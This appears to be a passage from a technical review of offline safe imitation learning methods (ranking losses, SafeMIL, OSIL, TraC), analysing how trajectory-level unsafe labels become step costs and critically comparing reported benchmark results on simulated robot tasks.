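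## How do ranking and contrastive losses turn trajectory labels into a cost for each step?

An unsafe label applies to a whole trajectory, although the violation may last only a few steps. The discriminators in DWBC, SafeDICE and UNIQ treat every step of D_N as a separate unsafe example and use the archive to identify which of those steps are ordinary. Ranking methods instead give each step a cost, add up the costs over the whole trajectory, and train the model until labeled unsafe trajectories have higher totals than unlabeled ones.

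Suppose that every trip lasts 1,000 steps and that unsafe trips differ from safe ones only in three steps of tailgating. The difference between the two totals is then

3 (c_tailgating − c_ordinary).

The model can widen this gap only by assigning a higher cost to tailgating than to ordinary driving, so it learns to locate the violation without a label for when it happened.

However, the model learns to assign cost to whatever distinguishes the labeled trajectories, which may not be the violation. If every crash recording also ends with 100 steps of the car standing on the verge, a small increase in the cost of standing widens the gap 33 times as much as the same increase for tailgating. The model would then get the total cost right but assign it to the wrong steps. This does little harm to a method that weights whole trajectories, but it can mislead one that weights individual steps.

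### The ranking baseline

The usual ranking loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a model of paired comparisons from 1952. If trajectories i and j have total rewards R_i and R_j, the probability that i ranks above j is

exp(R_i) / (exp(R_i) + exp(R_j)).

Equal totals give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) used this model in T-REX, which learns a reward for each state from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. Training maximizes the probability of the given ranking. For three simulated robots, the training data were 5,000 random pairs of 50-step segments, with each segment given the rank of the trajectory it came from. Some of these labels are wrong, because a poor trajectory can contain a good segment, but splitting trajectories this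 way turns a dozen demonstrations into thousands of examples.

T-REX then trains a policy by reinforcement learning in the environment, and its policies often performed more than twice as well as the best demonstration. An offline learner cannot do this. Jang and colleagues and Burnwal and colleagues therefore use a reduced version, the PPL baseline from the Six Rooms comparison (called T-REX-WBC in the SafeMIL paper). Its cloning weight is the learned reward r(s,a):

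minimize over π: −E_{(s,a) from D_U} [r(s,a) log π(a|s)].

The ranking loss leaves these weights partly undetermined, a problem that neither group mentions. Adding the same number to every r raises the totals of two equally long segments by the same amount, so the ranking loss doesn't change. The cloning weights do change, and a large added number makes them nearly equal. In the amber light example with smoothed data, where unsafe drivers brake 1% of the time, adding a number that makes the lowest reward zero gives a cloned policy that brakes 82% of the time, coasts 18% and never accelerates. Adding another 10 changes these to 37%, 37% and 26%, which is close to plain cloning. Both sets of rewards fit the ranking equally well, so the policy depends on which one the network happens to learn. If some rewards are negative, the cloning loss also pushes down the likelihood of those recorded actions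 without limit, as in the DExperts baseline.

### Does ranking favor the unsafe trajectories hidden in the archive?

Jang and colleagues raise a different objection. The baseline ranks unlabeled trajectories above unsafe ones, but some unlabeled trajectories are also unsafe, so the model will probably learn to prefer those too. In the OSIL paper, Burnwal and colleagues likewise say that the approach assumes the unlabeled trajectories are safe.

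With unlimited data this objection fails, as a short calculation shows that is in neither paper. Let C(τ) be the total learned cost of a trajectory τ, which is the same as a negative total reward, and let ρ_N(τ) and ρ_U(τ) be the probabilities of drawing τ from the unsafe and the unlabeled data. The ranking loss is

−E[log σ(C(τ_N) − C(τ_U))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Take any two trajectories, A and B. Training draws A as the unsafe one and B as the unlabeled one with frequency ρ_N(A) ρ_U(B), and the other way round with frequency ρ_N(B) ρ_U(A). The loss is lowest when σ(C(A) − C(B)) equals the first frequency divided by the sum of both, which gives

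C(A) − C(B) = log [ρ_N(A)/ρ_U(A)] − log [ρ_N(B)/ρ_U(B)].

The best total cost is therefore log x(τ) plus a constant, where x(τ) is the density ratio for whole trajectories. This cost depends on what happens in a trajectory, not on which dataset it came from. A labeled crash trip and an identical unlabeled trip in the archive receive the same cost, because pairs of such trips appear equally often in either order and their effects cancel. Pairs of a safe and an unsafe trip do not cancel, because the unsafe trip is more often the labeled one. For every α below 1, x(τ) rises with ρ_N(τ)/ρ_P(τ), where ρ_P is the distribution of safe trajectories. The cost therefore ranks safe and unsafe trajectories in the same order however many unsafe ones the archive contains, although the learner needs more data when safe ones are rare.

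The calculation also shows that ranking and discriminator methods estimate the same ratio for single-step segments. The best cost under ranking is log x(s,a) plus a constant, and log x(s,a) is the log-odds of an ordinary discriminator. For longer segments, a sum of step costs generally can't equal log x(τ), which levels off at log(1/α) for clearly unsafe behavior. The sum can still rank trajectories correctly, because log x(τ) rises with log(ρ_N/ρ_P), which is a sum over steps.

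The main risk is that the network memorizes the labeled trajectories. Ten labeled and 2,000 unlabeled trajectories make 20,000 pairs, and a network that only identifies the ten labeled ones ranks every pair correctly. Suppose that 30% of the unlabeled trajectories are unsafe and that behavior perfectly separates safe from unsafe. A model that scores only behavior must leave 30% of the pairs tied, so its average loss cannot fall below 0.3 × log 2, or about 0.21. A memorizing model can reach zero by giving every unlabeled trajectory the same low cost. The cloning weights are then equal, and training reduces to plain behavior cloning, which doesn't favor safe trajectories over hidden unsafe ones or the reverse.

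Brown and colleagues expected some overfitting and averaged five separately trained networks to reduce it. They also argue that the many pairwise constraints act as a regularizer. This argument is weaker for the baseline, whose ranking has only two levels. In a full ranking, a trajectory in the middle must rank above some trajectories and below others, whereas a labeled unsafe trajectory always ranks lower. Holding out a few labeled trajectories would reveal memorization, because a network that hasn't memorized should give them costs about as high as those of the labeled trajectories it trained on. But with only ten labels, each trajectory held out removes a tenth of the labels from training.

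The baseline's results are also evidence against the strong form of the objection. The baseline had the lowest cost of all the imitation methods on one of SafeMIL's six tasks, in which a robot circles close to a boundary.

### SafeMIL compares bags of trajectories

SafeMIL addresses the hidden unsafe trajectories by comparing groups. It borrows from multiple instance learning, where labels apply to "bags" of examples and a bag counts as positive if it contains at least one positive example. One might expect the trajectory to be the bag and its steps the examples, since an unsafe trajectory contains at least one unsafe step. Burnwal and colleagues instead put K whole trajectories in each bag. A bag drawn from D_N holds only unsafe trajectories. A bag drawn from D_U holds at least one safe trajectory with probability

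1 − α^K.

If half of the archive is safe, this is 0.996 at K = 8. If only a tenth is safe, it is 0.57.

The bag's score is the average learned cost of its trajectories:

Score(B) = (1/K) Σ_{τ in B} Σ_t γ^t ĉ(s_t,a_t),

where a neural network computes the step cost ĉ, which lies between 0 and 1. The loss is again the Bradley–Terry one, now applied to an unsafe bag B_n and an unlabeled bag B_u:

−E[log σ(Score(B_n) − Score(B_u))].

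Burnwal and colleagues support this by proving that the unsafe bag has the higher score with probability 1 − α^K, assuming that all unsafe trajectories have similar costs. If the costs are equal, a single safe trajectory in the unlabeled bag lowers that bag's average below the unsafe bag's, but if they differ, it may not offset several very dangerous trajectories in the same bag.

The table compares the theorem with a case in which unsafe costs vary. In the last column, all safe costs are equal, and unsafe costs follow a bell curve whose standard deviation is half the average gap between the two. These figures are calculated, not measured.

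| Safe share of the archive | Bag size K | Unsafe bag scores higher, equal costs | Unsafe bag scores higher, varying costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 99.6% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 128 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 8 | 57% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 128 | over 99.9% | 93% |

The 65% is higher than the theorem's 57% because ties between two entirely unsafe bags count as failures in the theorem, and varying costs break those ties. At K = 128, for the archive that is a tenth safe, the theorem gives about one wrong order in 700,000, while varying costs produce one in 15. Burnwal and colleagues kept the costs fairly similar by taking their unsafe trajectories from the top quarter by cost, but nobody would have made that selection in an ordinary archive of trips.

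Training does not need the theorem, because the loss averages over many comparisons and some of them can be wrong. It needs unsafe trajectories to cost more on average than those in the archive, which also holds at K = 1. The calculation for single trajectories extends to bags because the trajectories in a bag are independent draws, so the log density ratio of a bag is the sum of log x(τ) over its trajectories. If the cost could take any value, the best C(τ) would be K log x(τ) plus a constant, so the ranking of trajectories would be the same for every bag size.

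### What large bags teach the cost model

Because ĉ must stay between 0 and 1, large bags do have an effect, which follows from the loss although Burnwal and colleagues do not describe it. SafeMIL in practice fills its bags with short segments of H steps. As K grows, chance variation between bags averages out, and the score difference settles near

H Σ_{s,a} [d_N(s,a) − d_U(s,a)] ĉ(s,a),

ignoring the slight discounting within a segment. The loss falls as this number rises. The best cost is therefore 1 wherever a pair is more common in the unsafe data than in the archive, and 0 wherever it is less common. In other words, the learned cost turns into a test of whether x is above 1.

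This explains why SafeMIL does not need α. By the blend equation, d_N exceeds d_U exactly where d_N exceeds d_P, whatever the unsafe share. Each pair's cost is at most 1, so a rare pair with an extreme ratio can't dominate, whereas a single extreme output can ruin SafeDICE's estimate of α.

The learned cost can differ from the real one. If the speeds of safe and unsafe drivers follow bell curves of equal width, averaging 50 and 60 km/h respectively, the learned cost switches from 0 to 1 at 55 km/h, regardless of the legal limit. Safe drivers exceed 55 km/h 16% of the time and unsafe drivers 84%, so over a long trip the total costs separate the two groups very well. But the boundary depends on which drivers were recorded, so a different group of unsafe drivers would move it.

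With finite data, large bags don't prevent memorization. A flexible network can maximize the gap by giving every labeled step a cost of 1 and every unlabeled step a cost of 0. Every trajectory in the unlabeled archive then has the same total cost, 0.

Short segments also weaken the labels, since a segment from an unsafe run may contain nothing unsafe. In a 1,000-step trip with three consecutive steps of tailgating, a random five-step segment includes tailgating only 0.7% of the time. A bag of 128 such segments from unsafe trips includes tailgating 59% of the time, compared with 36% for an unlabeled bag if half of the archive is unsafe. Burnwal and colleagues argue more generally that averaging over a large bag preserves the difference despite mislabeled segments. Their tasks are much easier than this example because the unsafe runs violate the constraint far more often.

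### Tests of bag size and segment length

Burnwal and colleagues trained SafeMIL with bag sizes of 1, 8, 16, 64 and 128 on two tasks, with five runs each. On the swimming robot, the policy's cost fell as bags grew and then leveled off. When the task was to steer a small robot to a series of goals, bag sizes of 1 and 8 produced marginally safer policies than the sizes just above them, and larger bags brought only a marginal improvement.

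The swimming result is consistent with the theorem but does not show that the theorem's explanation is correct. If half of the archive is safe, a bag of 8 contains at least one safe trajectory 99.6% of the time, so any improvement from larger bags must have another cause. Larger bags also put more data into each training step. Burnwal and colleagues list a batch size of 32 and say they kept their settings the same unless stated otherwise. If so, each update used 4,096 segments from each dataset when K = 128, compared with 32 when K = 1. A fair test would use the same number of segments per update for both bag sizes.

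They also varied the segment length H over 1, 5 and 10 steps, with bags of 128. Safety was stable across these lengths on both tasks, though longer segments did slightly better on the goal task. The large-bag calculation predicts this stability, because in that limit the loss depends only on how often each pair occurs in the two datasets, and H only scales it. Since segments of a single step also work, the model doesn't need to learn from the order of events. For their main results, they used segments of 5 steps on the speed-limit tasks and 10 on the navigation tasks.

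### From the learned cost to cloning weights

SafeMIL clones the archive with one weight for each trajectory:

w(τ) = exp(−Σ_t γ^t ĉ(s_t,a_t) / β), with β = 0.5.

This form removes the ranking baseline's problem with added constants. Adding the same constant to every step cost multiplies the weights of equally long trajectories by the same factor, so the policy doesn't change. Burnwal and colleagues also describe a version that keeps only trajectories whose total cost is below a threshold, but they prefer the soft weights because these use all the data.

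Weighting whole trajectories can let evidence from one step affect the weight of another. In the fork example, ordinary weighted cloning could not use evidence from the lanes at the fork. A trajectory's weight includes the costs along the lane, so trips in the right lane, which most unsafe drivers take, also count for less at the fork. SafeDICE achieves something similar through the flow constraint. But the large-bag cost penalizes the right lane too heavily. It assigns a cost of 1 to every step there, so the cloned policy would almost never go right, while safe drivers do so on a tenth of their trips.

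The exponential can also be very steep. With γ = 0.99, the discounted costs of a 1,000-step run can add up to 100. Two runs with average step costs of 0.1 and 0.2 have totals of about 10 and 20, and the first gets 485 million times the weight of the second. Even among safe runs, if the totals have a standard deviation of 1, the weighting leaves about two effective runs out of every hundred, so the policy would copy a handful of trajectories. If SafeMIL computes its weights on five-step segments, which is one possible reading of its pseudocode, the total is at most 4.9 and the ratio at most about 18,000.

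Burnwal and colleagues compared weighting whole trajectories with weighting each step by 1 − ĉ. The two performed similarly, with step weights marginally better on the swimming robot and trajectory weights marginally better on the goal task. SafeMIL's results on these two tasks therefore do not depend much on weighting whole trajectories. The simulated robot tasks may also include few cases like the fork, where a choice looks harmless until much later.

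### How OSIL learns its cost

OSIL compares single segments instead of bags, and each segment is five steps long in the main experiments. Its cost model consists of an encoder f, which turns each state-action pair into a unit vector z, and a linear model g, which turns z into a cost c̃ between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the sum of a contrastive loss and a ranking loss.

Contrastive learning trains an encoder to place related examples close together and unrelated ones far apart. In the supervised form from which Burnwal and colleagues start, related examples share a class label. OSIL instead treats the steps of one segment as related. For a step t in a segment of H steps, the contrastive loss is

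−1/(H−1) Σ_{t′≠t} log [exp(z_t · z_t′ / 0.1) / Σ_k exp(z_t · z_k / 0.1)],

where t′ runs over the other steps of the segment and k over all steps in the batch, safe or unsafe. The product z_t · z_t′ is 1 for identical vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The divisor 0.1 makes the loss sensitive to small differences, so that a similarity of 0.9 counts about 150 times as much as one of 0.4.

The contrastive loss does not use the safety labels. It pushes apart two unsafe segments from different runs just as it does a safe and an unsafe one. Only the ranking loss separates unsafe from unlabeled behavior, by requiring a higher total cost for a segment from D_N than for one from D_U. It is the baseline's loss with costs in place of rewards. Burnwal and colleagues acknowledge that some of these comparisons are wrong, because D_U contains high-cost trajectories, but report that this did not hurt performance.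 The wrong comparisons need not hurt performance because pairs of unsafe segments cancel out.

The contrastive term makes the costs smoother over time. Steps close together in time get similar vectors, and a linear model gives similar vectors similar costs. This should help when violations last for a while, since evidence about one step also affects the costs of its neighbors, but it should hurt when a violation is brief, because some of its cost spreads to the harmless steps around it.

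Burnwal and colleagues trained OSIL with and without the contrastive loss on six tasks, with five runs each. Averaged over the tasks, the version with the loss had a clearly lower cost and a similar return. The swimming robot was the exception. They don't explain why, but a swimmer's speed may rise and fall with each stroke, so it crosses the limit too briefly for smoothing to help. They also tried segments of 2 to 30 steps on the circling task. Shorter segments tended to give safer policies and took less time to train, which fits the idea that only nearby steps should share a cost.

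### A cost critic in place of weights

OSIL uses its learned cost to train a critic Q(s,a), which estimates the total discounted cost of taking an action and following the current policy from then on. For each recorded step (s, a, s′), the critic's target is

c̃(s,a) + γ Q(s′, π(s′)),

and training reduces the squared difference between Q(s,a) and this target. To keep the target from shifting too quickly, it comes from a slowly updated copy of the critic. The critic can penalize an action whose harm comes later, which step weights cannot do. If the cost model puts the cost of a crash on the steps after it, the critic still passes that cost back to the actions that led there. One risk is that π(s′) may be an action that never occurs in the recordings, for which the critic may guess too low a cost.

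The policy must also perform the task, and OSIL has no reward. Burnwal and colleagues therefore derive a lower bound on its return. If J(π) is the expected return and π_U the policy behind the archive, then

J(π) ≥ J(π_U) − [2ε/(1−γ)] √(max_s KL(π_U ‖ π)),

where the KL divergence compares action probabilities in state s, and ε is the largest difference that a single action can make to the policy's return. The proof has three steps. The difference in return equals the sum of the advantages, under π, of the actions that π_U takes. In each state, the expected advantage is at most 2ε times the total variation distance between the two policies, because only actions on which they disagree can contribute. Pinsker's inequality then replaces that distance with the square root of the KL divergence. Since the archive's return is high, a policy close to the archive should have a high return too. Replacing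 the maximum over states with an average over the data turns the second term into ordinary behavioral cloning.

The bound justifies cloning but is uninformative about the policy OSIL is meant to find. At the amber light, drivers in the archive accelerate 30% of the time and safe drivers never do, so KL(π_U ‖ π) is infinite for the safe policy and the bound is minus infinity. The same is true of any policy that assigns zero probability to a recorded unsafe action. Stopping the proof one step earlier would give a finite bound, because the total variation distance here is only 0.3. That bound would still be loose, because the factor 2/(1−γ) is 200 at γ = 0.99.

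The resulting problem is to minimize the cloning loss subject to E[Q(s₀, π(s₀))] ≤ b, where s₀ is a starting state. OSIL replaces the constraint with a penalty:

minimize over π: −E_{D_U}[log π(a|s)] + μ E[Q(s₀, π(s₀))].

OSIL's training does not enforce a stated cost limit b. In the usual Lagrangian method, the penalty is μ (E[Q] − b), and μ rises while the cost exceeds b and falls once it is below. The limit acts only through these changes in μ, and OSIL sets μ by a rule that does not contain b. Restoring b would not be enough, because the ranking loss learns costs only relative to one another, so a limit of 25 real violations has no known equivalent on the learned scale.

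OSIL's rule for the penalty coefficient is

μ = μ̄ / mean of exp(Q(s₀,a₀) − Q(s₀,π(s₀))),

with μ̄ = 0.01 on the speed-limit tasks and 0.005 on the navigation tasks. If the policy's action costs 1 more than the recorded action a₀, the coefficient is 2.7 times μ̄, and if it costs 1 less, 0.37 times. The penalty therefore relaxes when the policy chooses less costly actions than the archive, even if its total cost is still too high. Both values of Q also assume that the current policy takes over after the first action, so their difference reflects a single decision. On the circling task, the adaptive rule gave lower costs than a fixed μ, although the result was sensitive to μ̄.

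A penalty cannot remove a recorded action completely, which weights can do. In a single state with separate actions and a fixed μ, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

π(a) = d_U(a) / (λ + μ Q(a)),

where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. At the amber light, let braking and coasting cost nothing and give accelerating the highest possible long-run cost, 100. With μ = 0.01, the policy still accelerates 16% of the time, compared with 30% in the archive. The robot policies choose from continuous actions, so there the penalty can shift the typical action away from the unsafe range instead.

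### How close is the learned cost to the true one?

Burnwal and colleagues checked OSIL's cost model in two ways. They first compared predicted and true total costs for the trajectories in D_U. The model recovered the true totals on three of the six tasks (the walking robot, the four-legged robot and the circling task). It recovered them only partially on the swimming robot and the other two navigation tasks. Their main text says that the model recovers the true cost function for "most environments", which overstates a result of three out of six.

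Even accurate totals would not show that the model assigns cost to the right steps. It could predict the total perfectly while spreading the cost of three seconds of tailgating evenly over the whole trip. The comparison also used trajectories from the training data.

For the second check, which is more informative about individual steps, Burnwal and colleagues ran OSIL with the true step costs and compared the resulting policies with those trained on the learned costs. The results were nearly identical on all three speed-limit tasks, even for the swimming robot, where the model had only partly recovered the trajectories' total costs. On the circling task, the true cost gave a better policy, although the learned totals had been accurate. A learned cost that had the right total for each trajectory but assigned it to the wrong steps could explain this. On the remaining two tasks, reaching goals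 and pressing buttons, the learned cost led to low-cost policies with lower returns than the true cost did, probably because the model assigns cost to some harmless behavior that these tasks require.

Steps that incur a cost seem easiest to identify when the current state and action directly reveal the violation, as a robot's speed does. In the navigation tasks, the cost depends on where the hazards are, and the model has to infer this from fewer examples of each situation.

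### Classifying trajectories with the policy itself

*Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (Gong, Kumar and Varakantham, 2024) presents TraC, which uses trajectory labels without learning a separate cost. Instead, the policy itself acts as the classifier. TraC is an offline safe reinforcement learning method, so its dataset includes rewards and costs. It first labels each trajectory using its total reward and total cost. Trajectories that meet the cost limit and rank near the top by return are desirable. Those that exceed the limit are undesirable, as are the safe ones with the lowest returns.

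A trajectory's score measures how much more likely its actions are under the new policy than under a reference policy π_ref, a plain clone of all the data:

ψ(τ) = ω Σ_t γ^t log [π(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t)],

where ω is a positive constant. The loss is −log σ(ψ) for a desirable trajectory and −log(1 − σ(ψ)) for an undesirable one. TraC also gives more weight to desirable trajectories with higher returns. Each term of the sum acts as a score for one step, so the policy takes on the job of dividing the trajectory's label among its steps.

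TraC's loss for an undesirable trajectory cannot fall below zero, whereas the plain likelihood penalty has no lower bound. The gradient that lowers ψ has size σ(ψ), which shrinks from 0.5 at the start, when the new policy equals the reference, to 0.007 once ψ reaches −5. But in a long trajectory, ψ can reach −5 without any single action becoming much less likely. With γ = 0.99, ω = 1 and 1,000 steps, making every action about 5% less likely is enough. Desirable trajectories counteract this decrease wherever they contain the same actions, so the method needs enough of them.

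Gong and colleagues tested this dependence on three tasks. A policy trained only on undesirable trajectories typically earned very low rewards, and its cost was also very high on one task, in which a four-legged robot runs in a circle. Training only on desirable trajectories gave high rewards at fairly low cost, and using both sets worked best. UNIQ's developers saw similar results when they trained only on unsafe demonstrations. Starting from a good clone also matters. Over eight tasks, leaving out the pretraining of the reference policy cut the average normalized reward from 0.61 to 0.12 and raised the normalized cost from 0.52 to 2.71. A normalized cost above 1 exceeds the limit.

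Hoang, Mai and Varakantham earlier combined imitation and avoidance in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (2023). Their method also selects good and bad trajectories by total reward and cost, and updates both sets as the policy improves. This suits a learner that can keep collecting trajectories, which an offline learner cannot do.

With only unsafe labels, the learner cannot sort the archive as TraC does. It could treat the whole archive as desirable, but the policy would then overshoot. In a problem with one state, and with a free offset in the classifier, the best policy under this loss is

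π(a) ∝ d_U(a) x(a)^(−1/ω).

This solution is the same as the one for the difference of KL divergences, except that ω replaces κ − 1, so the policy would also give up harmless coasting at the amber light.

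## How do the methods compare on benchmarks?

SafeDICE, UNIQ, SafeMIL and OSIL each had the lowest cost on most or all of the tasks tested in the paper that introduced it. These results are hard to combine because the researchers built different datasets, scored costs against different reference policies, and trained the older methods with different settings. For example, SafeDICE clearly beats plain behavior cloning in its own paper but not in most of the later comparisons.

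### The tasks, the data and the scores

All the tasks are simulated and come from three main collections. The RWRL suite adds safety constraints to standard control problems. In its Cartpole task, a cart has to swing a pole upright while staying within a permitted stretch of track. In Walker and Quadruped, a robot has to walk without moving its joints too fast.

Safety Gym contains navigation tasks with hazards and obstacles. In Goal, a robot visits a series of target positions, and in Button it presses a series of highlighted buttons. Jang and colleagues used a simple robot called Point for both. The UNIQ experiments added a car, which is harder to control, and two running robots with speed limits.

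The DSRL collection includes recorded trajectories as well as environments. SafeMIL and OSIL both use six of its tasks: three that limit a robot's speed (Walker2d, Swimmer and Ant) and three navigation tasks for the Point robot (Circle, Goal and Button). In Circle, the robot earns the most reward by circling close to boundaries that it must not cross.

| Method tested | Labeled unsafe trajectories | Unlabeled trajectories | Contents of the unlabeled data |
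|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDICE | 10 to 80 | 2,000 to 5,000 | Runs of one safe and one unsafe policy |
| UNIQ | 1 to 500, depending on the experiment | 1,700 to 3,200 | Runs of a constrained and an unconstrained policy, mixed 1:1, 1:4 or 1:16 |
| SafeMIL | 50 | 200 | Trajectories from the lowest and highest quarters by cost |
| OSIL | 50 | 673 on Circle | Trajectories above the reward threshold, whatever their cost |

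Some of these datasets separate safe and unsafe runs less cleanly than others. In UNIQ's data for the Point robot's Goal task, the constrained policy's runs had an average cost of 22.3 and a standard deviation of 28. The limit was 25, so some of the supposedly safe runs must have exceeded it. For OSIL, Burnwal and colleagues drew the labeled trajectories at random from the top 30% by cost and also left them in the unlabeled data.

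The scores also differ in precision. Jang and colleagues ran each trained policy 500 times, so their CVaR cost averages the worst 50 runs. Burnwal and colleagues used 50 runs for SafeMIL and OSIL, so theirs averages the worst ten. Both groups repeated the training with five random seeds. Jang and colleagues also report the share of runs that violated the constraint, but they don't state the cost limit they used.

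### SafeDICE's results from 2023

The table shows the results Jang and colleagues published for SafeDICE and four baselines. The last column is for COptiDICE, which they trained on the same data plus the true rewards and costs.

| Task and measure | BC | DWBC | PPL | DExperts | SafeDICE | COptiDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cartpole:** normalized return | 100.2 | 99.8 | 83.7 | 100.3 | 99.9 | 108.0 |
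| Mean cost | 184.4 | 190.0 | 229.8 | 186.2 | 154.9 | 97.6 |
| Runs in violation | 48% | 47% | 48% | 48% | 34% | 6% |
| CVaR 10% cost | 393 | 409 | 441 | 397 | 404 | 184 |
| **Walker:** normalized return | 98.4 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 95.2 | 99.7 | 98.1 |
| Mean cost | 152.3 | 105.6 | 128.5 | 173.2 | 68.9 | 77.9 |
| Runs in violation | 22% | 11% | 17% | 27% | 0% | 1% |
| CVaR 10% cost | 531 | 378 | 479 | 518 | 125 | 160 |
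| **Quadruped:** normalized return | 100.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 97.1 | 99.7 | 87.4 |
| Mean cost | 178.1 | 167.2 | 169.9 | 178.8 | 148.2 | 130.2 |
| Runs in violation | 38% | 34% | 35% | 38% | 24% | 16% |
| CVaR 10% cost | 328 | 317 | 320 | 318 | 309 | 263 |
| **Goal:** normalized return | 94.1 | 93.9 | 94.4 | 87.8 | 92.0 | 93.0 |
| Mean cost | 51.5 | 48.0 | 52.3 | 50.8 | 39.5 | 48.8 |
| Runs in violation | 38% | 31% | 37% | 36% | 21% | 32% |
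| CVaR 10% cost | 110 | 109 | 111 | 113 | 93 | 107 |
| **Button:** normalized return | 88.6 | 85.5 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 71.5 | 94.1 |
| Mean cost | 98.2 | 96.3 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 70.7 | 111.1 |
| Runs in violation | 49% | 47% | 50% | 49% | 30% | 58% |
| CVaR 10% cost | 221 | 225 | 229 | 226 | 186 | 238 |

Among the five imitation methods, SafeDICE had the lowest mean cost and the fewest violations on every task. Its mean cost was several standard errors below the next lowest each time. It did this even though only DWBC and DExperts had their settings tuned by search.

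A method can beat the baselines without recovering the safe policy, so the next table compares SafeDICE's cost with that of the unlabeled safe demonstrations in the archive. The last two columns show what share of the gap between plain cloning and the safe demonstrations each method closed, calculated from the published averages.

| Task | Cost of safe demonstrations | SafeDICE's cost | Gap closed by DWBC | Gap closed by SafeDICE |
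|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 72.0 | 154.9 | none | 26% |
| Walker | 56.1 | 68.9 | 49% | 87% |
| Quadruped | 97.0 | 148.2 | 14% | 37% |
| Goal | 13.8 | 39.5 | 9% | 32% |
| Button | 12.1 | 70.7 | 2% | 32% |

SafeDICE comes close to the safe demonstrations only on Walker. Its cost is almost three times theirs on Goal and almost six times theirs on Button. Jang and colleagues also ran their ablation and sensitivity tests on Walker, so most of the detailed evidence about SafeDICE comes from its best task. Even on Walker, SafeDICE's lead depends on the number of labels. The table uses ten labeled trajectories, and with 50, PPL did about as well as SafeDICE.

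On Button, SafeDICE's return was well below the clone's. Jang and colleagues consider this desirable because the safe policy also had a low return on this task. That is a fair reading, although their text mistakenly calls the low-cost demonstrations "non-preferred" here and makes the same mistake when describing the source of the labeled data. The costs in their appendix show that the labeled unsafe trajectories came from the policy trained without a constraint.

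Cartpole is the only task where SafeDICE did not improve the worst runs. SafeDICE's CVaR cost was 404, slightly above the clone's 393. Jang and colleagues explain that the cart sometimes starts in a position where a violation is unavoidable. But COptiDICE had a CVaR cost of 184 on the same task and violated the constraint in only 6% of runs, so these starting positions can account for only a small part of SafeDICE's 34% violation rate.

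### Rewards and costs do not guarantee a better policy

Jang and colleagues included COptiDICE as an "oracle", which would normally set an upper limit on performance, but its cost was higher than SafeDICE's on Walker, Goal and Button. Its cost was lower on Cartpole and Quadruped.

On Button, COptiDICE had a higher mean cost than the plain clone, which ignores safety (111.1 against 98.2). It violated the constraint in 58% of runs and had the highest return. One possible reason is the estimation error that Lee and colleagues had already found. If COptiDICE underestimates the cost, it will choose rewarding but unsafe behavior more often than the clone does.

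Burnwal and colleagues used COptiDICE as the reference policy for SafeMIL's scores, describing it as representing the best achievable combination of high reward and low cost. Their results contradict that description on two tasks. On Goal, all five imitation methods had normalized returns between 1.46 and 1.75, where 1 is COptiDICE's return. On Button, all five had a lower mean cost than COptiDICE.

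### SafeMIL's results and the figure of 3.7

Burnwal and colleagues report SafeMIL's cost minus COptiDICE's cost on the same task, so a negative number means safer than COptiDICE. The table gives this difference, with the normalized return in parentheses. The baseline they call T-REX-WBC appears under its other name, PPL.

| Task | BC | DWBC | PPL | SafeDICE | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 14.7 (0.97) | 18.9 (0.97) | 9.3 (0.96) | 6.9 (0.97) | 1.2 (0.99) |
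| Swimmer | 89.8 (0.87) | 118.4 (0.82) | 60.4 (0.80) | 142.6 (0.88) | 10.2 (0.87) |
| Ant | 38.5 (1.00) | 44.6 (1.01) | 25.7 (0.99) | 41.0 (1.01) | 0.9 (0.95) |
| Circle | 83.4 (1.08) | 84.7 (1.08) | 4.8 (0.88) | 65.4 (1.04) | 39.2 (0.94) |
| Goal | 10.3 (1.70) | 15.1 (1.64) | 11.0 (1.59) | 11.1 (1.75) | 5.6 (1.46) |
| Button | −10.7 (1.02) | −15.4 (1.14) | −15.1 (0.90) | −11.1 (1.08) | −10.3 (0.95) |

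SafeMIL has the lowest cost on four of the six tasks. Its lead is clear on Swimmer, Ant and Goal, but on Walker2d its 95% confidence interval overlaps slightly with SafeDICE's. On Circle, PPL is far safer but has a somewhat lower return. On Button, SafeMIL has the highest cost of the five methods, though its confidence interval overlaps with those of all the others except PPL, which is clearly safer.

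Mean costs don't show all of the remaining risk. On Goal, SafeMIL reduced the mean excess from the clone's 10.3 to 5.6. In the worst fifth of runs, it reduced the excess only from 49 to 41, and the intervals for those two figures overlap.

The claim that SafeMIL performs 3.7 times better than the best baseline is based on a median over the six tasks. For each task, Burnwal and colleagues divided the lowest excess among the baselines by SafeMIL's excess. The ratios are 29.9 on Ant, 6.0 on Swimmer, 5.5 on Walker2d, 1.9 on Goal, 0.5 on Button and 0.1 on Circle. The median is halfway between the middle two, 5.5 and 1.9, so no task has a ratio of 3.7. The Button ratio has no clear meaning because both excesses are negative, but it doesn't affect the median.

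These ratios also depend heavily on the cost of COptiDICE, the reference policy. On Ant, SafeMIL's cost is almost equal to COptiDICE's, so the ratio there has a denominator close to zero. If COptiDICE's cost were 5 lower on every task, each excess would rise by 5, and the same calculation would give about 1.7 instead of 3.7, even though the imitation policies would behave the same.

Another reasonable summary is to average each method's excess across the six tasks before comparing the methods. SafeMIL's average is 7.8, about half of PPL's 16.0, which is the lowest among the baselines. This is a real improvement, and the comparison is more even than the 3.7 because it includes the loss on Circle at full size.

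The training settings may have contributed to SafeMIL's lead. Burnwal and colleagues fixed DWBC's η at 0.5 on every task, whereas Jang and colleagues had searched for the best value. SafeMIL's bags are also large, so each update of its cost model seems to have used at least 20,000 steps from each dataset, while each update of a baseline's discriminator used 128.

### OSIL's results and the figure of 2.8

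For OSIL, Burnwal and colleagues changed the reference policy to the Constrained Decision Transformer, another offline method that learns from true rewards and costs. On their scale, 0 is the reference policy's cost and 1 is the maximum cost of a run. They present the results for each task as learning curves, without a table of scores.

OSIL reached low costs on both groups of tasks, close to those of the Constrained Decision Transformer. Most of the baselines also reached low costs on Walker2d, so that task is weak evidence of which method is better. PPL generally came second. It did better than plain cloning and SafeDICE, which performed similarly on most tasks.

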